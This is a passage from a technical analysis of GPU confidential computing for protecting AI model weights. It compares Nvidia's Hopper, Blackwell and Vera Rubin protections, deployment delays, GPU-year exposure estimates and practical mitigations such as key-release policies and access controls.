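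Physical attacks remain a concern because the owner still has the server. Nvidia's product page doesn't specify whether Confidential Bare Metal requires the CPU to encrypt its memory. Without encryption, someone who tapped the memory could read the weights directly, which is much easier than the attacks on encrypted CPU memory. The page also doesn't explain how the GPU and CPU establish trust without a confidential VM, or what keeps the machine's remote management tools out.

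Confidential Bare Metal might bring some of these protections to Grace Blackwell, since it seems to need less from the CPU. But Nvidia doesn't name Grace Blackwell in its description of the service. A developer considering a GB300 rack should ask for an attestation report that covers the CPU, the GPUs and the switches before assuming the service applies to it.

### What Nvidia promises for Vera Rubin

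Nvidia promises to remove the rack-scale exception with Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to Grace Blackwell. The rack has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 of Nvidia's new Vera CPUs. Nvidia describes it as a "unified security domain" that includes the GPUs, the CPUs and the connections between them, and promises speeds close to an unencrypted system's.

If this works as described, the Vera CPU will provide the protection that Intel and AMD processors provide today, and one customer will be able to use 72 GPUs confidentially instead of eight. Nvidia also promises to protect the GPU's memory, but this could mean either encryption or the kind of access control that Hopper already has.

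Customers who prefer Intel or AMD (x86) processors can choose a smaller version, the HGX Rubin NVL8. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* describes it as an x86 server that connects eight Rubin GPUs. It resembles today's HGX B200 and B300 servers, so confidential VMs should be easier to offer on it than on the rack.

Rubin is already shipping in large numbers. It brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter ending October 25, 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). NVIDIA reports that Rubin racks are running at several cloud companies, and that one of them, CoreWeave, got ten times as much throughput per megawatt as on Grace Blackwell. That result isn't a test of confidential computing.

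Cloud companies have been more cautious about the confidential mode. Google announced its Vera Rubin machines as bare metal and used the RTX PRO 6000 for its preview of confidential VMs on Blackwell. CoreWeave says it intends to offer Rubin's confidential computing across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink. This includes the HGX Rubin NVL8, which it expects to have in the last quarter of 2026. It plans to start with selected bare-metal systems and add other deployment types later, so its early customers may have to run the machines themselves.

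## How long does a fix in silicon take to reach the GPUs that hold weights?

Customers waited a little over three years for encrypted links between GPUs, from the H100's arrival in late 2022 to the first supported setup on the B200 in early 2026. The fix needed a new chip, so Hopper GPUs won't get it. A developer whose weights are on Hopper also has to wait for the operator to replace the machine, which can take longer than all the earlier steps combined.

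### From the H100 to encrypted links

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2022 | The H100 reaches the market |
| July 2023 | Nvidia opens CC mode to early users |
| February 2024 | Nvidia releases CC mode for general use, with one GPU per VM |
| March 2024 | Nvidia announces Blackwell |
| June 2024 | Nvidia's release notes include Protected PCIe |
| November 2024 to January 2025 | Blackwell sells in large numbers for the first time |
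| February to May 2025 | Nvidia finishes Protected PCIe |
| August 2025 | Nvidia releases single-GPU CC mode on the B200 for general use |
| January to April 2026 | Nvidia's deployment guide adds encrypted multi-GPU mode on the B200 |
| July 2026 | Nvidia lists the same mode for the B300 |

TEE-I/O is missing from the table because independent tests in mid-2026 still found Blackwell servers using bounce buffers.

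The H100's arrival date comes from *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a page by the confidential computing company Edgeless Systems. The dates of the first two CC releases come from Nertney and Mandakolathur. Blockchain.News' *NVIDIA RTX PRO 4500 Blackwell GPU Boosts AI Workloads with vGPU 20* dates Blackwell's introduction to March 2024. Nvidia reported about $11 billion in Blackwell revenue for the quarter that ended in January 2025, the chip's first large quarter.

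The dates of the two multi-GPU modes are less certain. *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing* (Nertney, 2026) added multi-GPU instructions for Hopper in February 2025 and instructions for Ubuntu 25.04 in May. NVIDIA's undated announcement of the finished Protected PCIe mode requires that Ubuntu version on AMD servers, so the mode probably became final in spring 2025. The guide added Blackwell on January 7, 2026. Its April edition lists the B200 with several GPUs but changed only the terminology, so encrypted links probably date from January 2026, and from April at the latest.

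These dates give the following intervals, taking "late 2022" as November:

| From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|
| H100 on the market | General release of CC mode | 15 |
| H100 on the market | Finished Protected PCIe | 27–30 |
| First large Blackwell sales | Single-GPU CC mode on the B200 | 7–9 |
| First large Blackwell sales | Encrypted multi-GPU mode on the B200 | 12–14 |
| Blackwell announced | Encrypted multi-GPU mode on the B200 | 22 |
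| H100 on the market | Encrypted multi-GPU mode on the B200 | 38 |

The last row comes closest to what a customer with a large model experienced. Counting from when Nvidia finished Protected PCIe gives only 8 to 11 months, but by then Blackwell was already in customers' servers.

### Where the time went

Nvidia hasn't said when it decided to build encryption into NVLink, but it must have decided well before it announced Blackwell in March 2024. Hopper's CC mode had been on general release for a month by then, and Protected PCIe wasn't yet in the release notes. So Nvidia was building the fix before most customers could use the mode that needed it.

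NVLink encryption therefore makes the wait look shorter than it would be for an unexpected flaw. The manufacturer can't start on a fix for such a flaw until researchers discover it, and if the next chip's design is already final by then, the fix has to wait for the chip after that. TEE.fail exploited a flaw of this kind in CPU memory encryption in 2025. Intel and AMD have promised no fix for their existing processors, so customers still can't say when the wait will end.

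Blackwell took about ten months to go from announcement to large sales. Nvidia had trouble making enough working chips in 2024 and had to change one of the masks, the stencils used to print a chip's circuits.

Software then took about another year. The B200s that customers received in early 2025 had encryption hardware in their links, but Nvidia's August 2025 release still limited each confidential VM to one GPU. Part of the delay came from outside Nvidia, because the host system Nertney lists for the B200, Ubuntu 25.10, came out only in October 2025. The operator also has to install Fabric Manager, load a driver module for controlling the switches, and change how Fabric Manager divides up the links. Ubuntu supports interim versions like 25.10 for nine months, so an operator who followed the guide in January needed another upgrade by the summer. Nvidia added Ubuntu 26.04 in version 1.1.0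 of its setup for confidential containers.

The same guide helps explain why TEE-I/O is late. Intel planned production support for its part of TEE-I/O in version 2.1 of the TDX Module, but in April 2026 Nertney still told owners of Xeon 6 servers to install version 2.0.08.

Customers who rent their GPUs also have to wait for the cloud company. According to BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems*, Corvex completed its production deployment on March 3, 2026, about two months after Nertney updated the guide. Nvidia's software supported CC mode on the RTX PRO 6000 in August 2025, but Google's confidential VMs with that GPU were still in preview about 11 months later, in July 2026, according to *Google Cloud Expands Confidential Computing for AI Workloads Globally* (2026).

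### Software fixes on the same GPUs

Nvidia updates its data-center driver every few months. Nvidia's *Version 595.58.03(Linux)/595.97(Windows)* (2026) came out on March 24, *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)* (2026) 35 days later on April 28, and *Version 595.91.07(Linux)/596.86(Windows)* (2026) 97 days after that on August 3. A fix that fits into a driver can reach customers within one to three months of Nvidia writing it.

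NVIDIA has fixed small bugs in confidential mode at about that pace. In August 2025 it reported that version 2.26.2 of NCCL, its library for communication between GPUs, slowed some programs in Protected PCIe by up to 10%, and that version 2.26.3 fixed the problem. Version 1.6.0 of the Hopper server firmware made a GPU or switch more likely to drop off the PCIe bus during a power cycle, and version 1.7.0 fixed that.

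New features took much longer, even when they needed no new hardware. After the first general release, Hopper customers waited 18 months to run several confidential VMs on one server, and up to 18 months for automatic key replacement in single-GPU mode. Encrypted links on the B200 arrived 12 to 14 months after the first large sales, so Nvidia's software can take as long to release as its hardware.

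The two kinds of fix differ more in which GPUs they reach after release. Any operator with a Hopper server could install the August 2025 software and run several confidential VMs. The encrypted links Nvidia released for the B200 did not change the H100s that operators already owned.

Installing a software fix still takes some work. To update Intel's TDX Module, the operator copies two files into the startup partition and reboots, according to Nertney. Installing a new GPU driver also interrupts the model. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, unloading the old driver destroys the session keys, and the GPU can't establish new ones until a reset has wiped it.

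Testing can add a longer delay. Nertney warns that Nvidia supports only specific combinations of hardware and software, and server makers publish their own lists. Lenovo Press lists firmware 1.7.0 and driver 570 as tested on one of its Hopper servers. Nvidia's August 2025 release, with driver 580, requires firmware 1.8.0. A customer who uses only the versions Lenovo has tested can't get the newer features until Lenovo tests the newer versions.

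### What one change of generation can show

Blackwell's encrypted links came about a year after large-scale sales began, and TEE-I/O is later still. Buyers of a new generation should probably expect a similar delay between buying a chip and getting its protections, and ask which features work on delivery.

Future gaps may be shorter. Nvidia took about 15 months from the first H100 sales to a general release of CC mode, but only 7 to 9 months on Blackwell, probably because much of the software already existed.

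But one example isn't enough for a reliable average. Hopper was Nvidia's first attempt, and Blackwell reused its basic design. The B200 also uses the same Intel and AMD processors as Hopper, while Vera Rubin brings a new CPU and extends protection across a whole rack. So Rubin might take longer than Blackwell did, even though Nvidia now has more experience.

Rubin will provide the next comparison. Nvidia launched the Vera Rubin NVL72 at the CES trade show in January 2026, according to VentureBeat, and was selling Rubin in large numbers by the autumn. If Rubin's confidential mode followed 12 to 14 months after autumn 2026, customers would get it in late 2027. CoreWeave plans to start with bare-metal systems, which suggests that some customers will get it sooner.

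### How long Hopper will stay in service

Company accounts give a rough idea of how long data-center GPUs last. Alphabet and Microsoft spread the cost of their servers over six years, and Meta over five and a half. In January 2025, Amazon shortened its period from six years to five for some servers, citing the pace of AI development as a reason. These are accounting estimates, so a company can scrap a GPU earlier or keep it running longer.

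On a five-year schedule, the first H100s would stay in service until late 2027, and an H200 bought in 2025 until 2030. Almost every Hopper GPU is still within its accounting life in late 2026.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company had sold about four million Hopper GPUs, not counting China. Neither Nvidia nor the large cloud companies publish how many are still running. If operators had already retired a quarter of them, which is probably an overestimate given their depreciation periods, three million would remain.

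A fix in silicon matters for only some of these GPUs. Many run open-weight models, so they hold no secret weights. Others hold valuable weights but don't run in CC mode, and their owners could improve security considerably by turning it on before they buy new hardware. The number of Hopper GPUs that run secret models in Protected PCIe isn't public.

### An example with 60,000 GPUs

Suppose a company has 60,000 Hopper GPUs that all hold secret weights, and that it replaces them with Blackwell at a steady rate over three years. One GPU that stays in service for one year after the fix is available counts as one GPU-year of exposure. Some GPUs leave on the first day and some at the end of the third year, so the average is a year and a half. For *N* GPUs replaced over *T* years, the total is

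*N × T ÷ 2 = 60,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 90,000 GPU-years*

If the company has to wait before it can start, perhaps for software or deliveries, every GPU stays exposed until then. Each month of waiting adds 5,000 GPU-years of exposure, and a full year would raise the total to 150,000.

Fixing the flaw with a driver update would result in roughly an eighth as much exposure as replacing the hardware. If customers waited 35 days for the next driver and the company then took 60 days to install it everywhere, the average GPU would stay exposed for 65 days, and the total exposure would be about 10,700 GPU-years.

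The company can't do much about how fast it gets new GPUs, but it can choose which weights to move to them first. Suppose its most sensitive model runs on 6,000 of its 60,000 GPUs. New GPUs arrive at 20,000 a year, so the first 6,000 take 3.6 months to arrive.

| Order of replacement | Last sensitive GPU replaced after | Exposure of the sensitive model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive model first | 3.6 months | 900 GPU-years |
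| No particular order | About 3 years | 9,000 GPU-years |
| Sensitive model last | 3 years | 17,100 GPU-years |

Moving the sensitive model first cuts its exposure by 90%, and the company doesn't have to buy more GPUs. The fleet's total exposure stays at 90,000 because the less valuable models wait longer.

The benefit shrinks as sensitive models take up more of the fleet, and disappears if a company calls every model sensitive. When a fraction *s* of the GPUs holds sensitive weights, moving those weights first reduces their exposure to *s* times what it would be in random order. For example, if a tenth of the GPUs hold them, a tenth of the exposure remains.

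GPU-years are also an imperfect measure of risk, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights. The 6,000 GPUs fill 750 servers, and each server may hold a full copy. Suppose the chance of theft through the unencrypted links is one in 10,000 per server each year. The chance that the model is stolen during the move is then about 10.6% if the order is random and 1.1% if the model moves first. This assumes that thieves choose servers at random. A real attacker would look for the least protected server, so the date when the last poorly protected server's copy is removed matters more than the average number of servers that hold one.

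Moving the weights to new GPUs only helps if the company runs those GPUs in CC mode and deletes the old copies, including backups on the Hopper machines' disks. It can't undo an earlier theft.

### What a developer can do before the new chips arrive

#### Sorting weights by hardware

A developer can decide which GPU generation each model may run on and reserve the newest hardware for the weights it most wants to protect. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* argues that overall security depends on "the least secure chip and data center in the deployment footprint". One forgotten copy of a model's weights on an old server can therefore undo the protection of all the other copies.

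Sorting reduces flexibility because the developer can't use idle Hopper servers when demand for the sensitive model suddenly rises. The developer has to keep spare Blackwell capacity or turn requests away. Nvidia's setup for confidential containers also requires every GPU on a server to be in CC mode, so operators who use it can't run ordinary jobs on a confidential server's unused GPUs.

#### Protected PCIe in a guarded room

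Reading Hopper's unencrypted links takes prolonged physical access to the server. Cameras, tamper seals, a rule that nobody enters alone, and a log of every time a server is opened make that access much harder to get. These measures also help against TEE.fail.

The cost of guarding each server depends on how many share a room. Keeping one guard on duty around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about $440,000 at $50 an hour. That is $440 a year per server in a hall with 1,000 servers, but $44,000 per server for ten servers in a customer's own building. It's also doubtful how much a guard can do if the customer pays them and owns the building. A developer in that position should put its own staff or cameras on site, or keep large models off Hopper there.

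#### One GPU per model

In single-GPU mode, nothing crosses NVLink, so the missing encryption doesn't matter. The H200 has 141 GB of memory, and a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each uses about half of it.

This option rules out the largest models, which are often the most worth stealing. It also slows each answer, because one GPU does work that eight could have shared. A server that runs the same model in eight such VMs holds eight copies of the weights.

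#### Strict rules for releasing keys

A developer can write its hardware policy into the rules of the key broker, which releases decryption keys after attestation. The broker might release the key for the largest model only to Blackwell GPUs, accept Hopper GPUs in single-GPU mode for small models, and accept Protected PCIe only from listed servers in guarded rooms. It should reject CC-DevTools mode and old firmware in every case.

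This costs little money, but mistakes can take a model offline. New firmware produces new measurements, and if the broker's list of approved measurements doesn't include them, an updated server can't get its key after a restart. The safe order is to approve the new version, update the servers, and then remove the old version from the list. Until the old version is removed, a dishonest operator can go back to it and still pass attestation, so the developer shouldn't leave both versions on the list for long.

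None of these rules stops an operator who can forge the CPU's report, as in TEE.fail.

#### Purchase contracts

Besides asking for hardware that supports TEE-I/O, buyers can require the supplier to test and deliver security updates by a fixed deadline, which would shorten the delay seen in lists like Lenovo's. Fewer suppliers will qualify, and prices may be higher.

Contracts should tie payment to features that work on delivery, not to a manufacturer's plans. Nvidia described the limit of one GPU per confidential VM as "temporary" for both the B200 and Hopper's single-GPU mode. It lifted the limit on the B200 within about eight months, but Hopper's single-GPU mode still has it.

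### What RAND and the AI companies ask for

The best-known study of this problem, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), describes 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and recommends confidential computing as one of several high-priority measures. The others include keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, hardening the software people use to access the model, and running insider-threat programs. The researchers think developers would also need new hardware to withstand the most capable governments. It would hold the weights and allow nothing except running the model, much as a bank's security module uses a key without revealing it.

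That year, OpenAI made more specific requests of chip makers in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*. It asked for GPUs that can prove they are genuine, and for weights to stay encrypted until they are loaded onto the GPU. It also asked for each GPU to have its own cryptographic identity, so that a developer can encrypt weights for particular GPUs.

Hopper and Blackwell can prove their identity, but neither keeps the weights encrypted all the way to the GPU, because the confidential VM decrypts them first. TEE-I/O wouldn't change this if the VM still decrypts the weights. A GPU that received the developer's key directly and decrypted the weights itself would come much closer to what OpenAI asked for.

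Besides confidential computing, Anthropic relies on measures that work with any chip. When it introduced stricter protections in May 2025, it described limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. The weights of a large model take up a lot of storage, so a limit gives the company time to notice a theft. Transferring one terabyte takes about 28 hours at 10 MB per second and almost 12 days at 1 MB per second.

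Companies have announced several deployments of Nvidia's technology:

- **Google** offers its Gemini models on Blackwell servers in customers' own buildings. According to IT-Online, CC mode there protects both the customer's prompts and the model.
- **SpaceXAI**, which makes the Grok models, is working with the server maker Dell to protect model weights on Blackwell at business customers' sites, according to NVIDIA.
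- **Apple** is extending Private Cloud Compute, its system for running AI requests on servers, to Nvidia GPUs at Google Cloud. NVIDIA describes the benefit mainly as privacy for Apple's users, with no emphasis on weights.
- **Deepgram**, a voice AI company, uses CC mode with the security company Fortanix to keep its weights protected on customers' premises, also according to NVIDIA's product page.

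Three of the four announcements involve a company's weights in somebody else's building. The building's operator has physical access to the hardware, so these companies gain the most from Blackwell's encrypted links. The announcements don't include the number of GPUs or how the companies protect the CPU's memory. Outsiders also learn little from them about the servers where a frontier laboratory trains and serves most of its models.

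### Should this upgrade come first?

There is a good case for putting it later. A thief who wants the weights can bribe or threaten an employee who already has access, break into the developer's network, or exploit a bug in the software that runs the model. None of these requires a probe on a circuit board, and most can be done from another country. Encrypted links don't stop any of them, since the employee or the approved program receives the weights in readable form. NVIDIA acknowledges that its confidential containers don't cover weaknesses in applications or the security of networks and storage outside the protected VM.

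To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer faces a 5% chance each year of losing its weights to an insider or a software attack, and a 0.1% chance of losing them through a tapped NVLink connection. Encrypting the links removes at most 0.1 percentage points of risk. Halving the first risk, perhaps by giving fewer people access and limiting outgoing data, removes 2.5 points, or 25 times as much, and may cost less than a single rack of GPUs.

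Blackwell's advantage is small even against an attacker inside the data center. It protects NVLink, on which nobody has publicly demonstrated an attack, but leaves open the easier route through the CPU's memory, which researchers have already attacked with cheap equipment.

Supporters of the upgrade can answer that most developers will buy Blackwell anyway because it runs models faster. The security benefits then have to justify only turning on CC mode, which can reduce speed by a few percent with well-adapted software, and moving the most sensitive weights first, not the price of the GPUs. Those steps are small enough to take alongside better access controls.

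Which risks matter most also depends on where the servers are. In a developer's own data center, only a few people, chosen by the developer, can touch the servers. In a customer's building, the customer can work on the hardware for months without anyone noticing, while the developer's own insiders are no more dangerous than before. A developer that ships a large model to a customer's building therefore has a much stronger reason to insist on Blackwell and some protection for the CPU's memory.

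On balance, a developer that still gives many employees direct access to its weights should restrict that access before it worries about NVLink. But it should tell chip makers what it needs now. Access rules can change in a week, while new hardware takes years to go from a request to a working server, so a developer that waits until physical attacks are its biggest problem will be exposed to them for years. The most useful requests today are probably for CPU memory that resists recording and for GPUs that decrypt weights themselves, since Blackwell provides neither.
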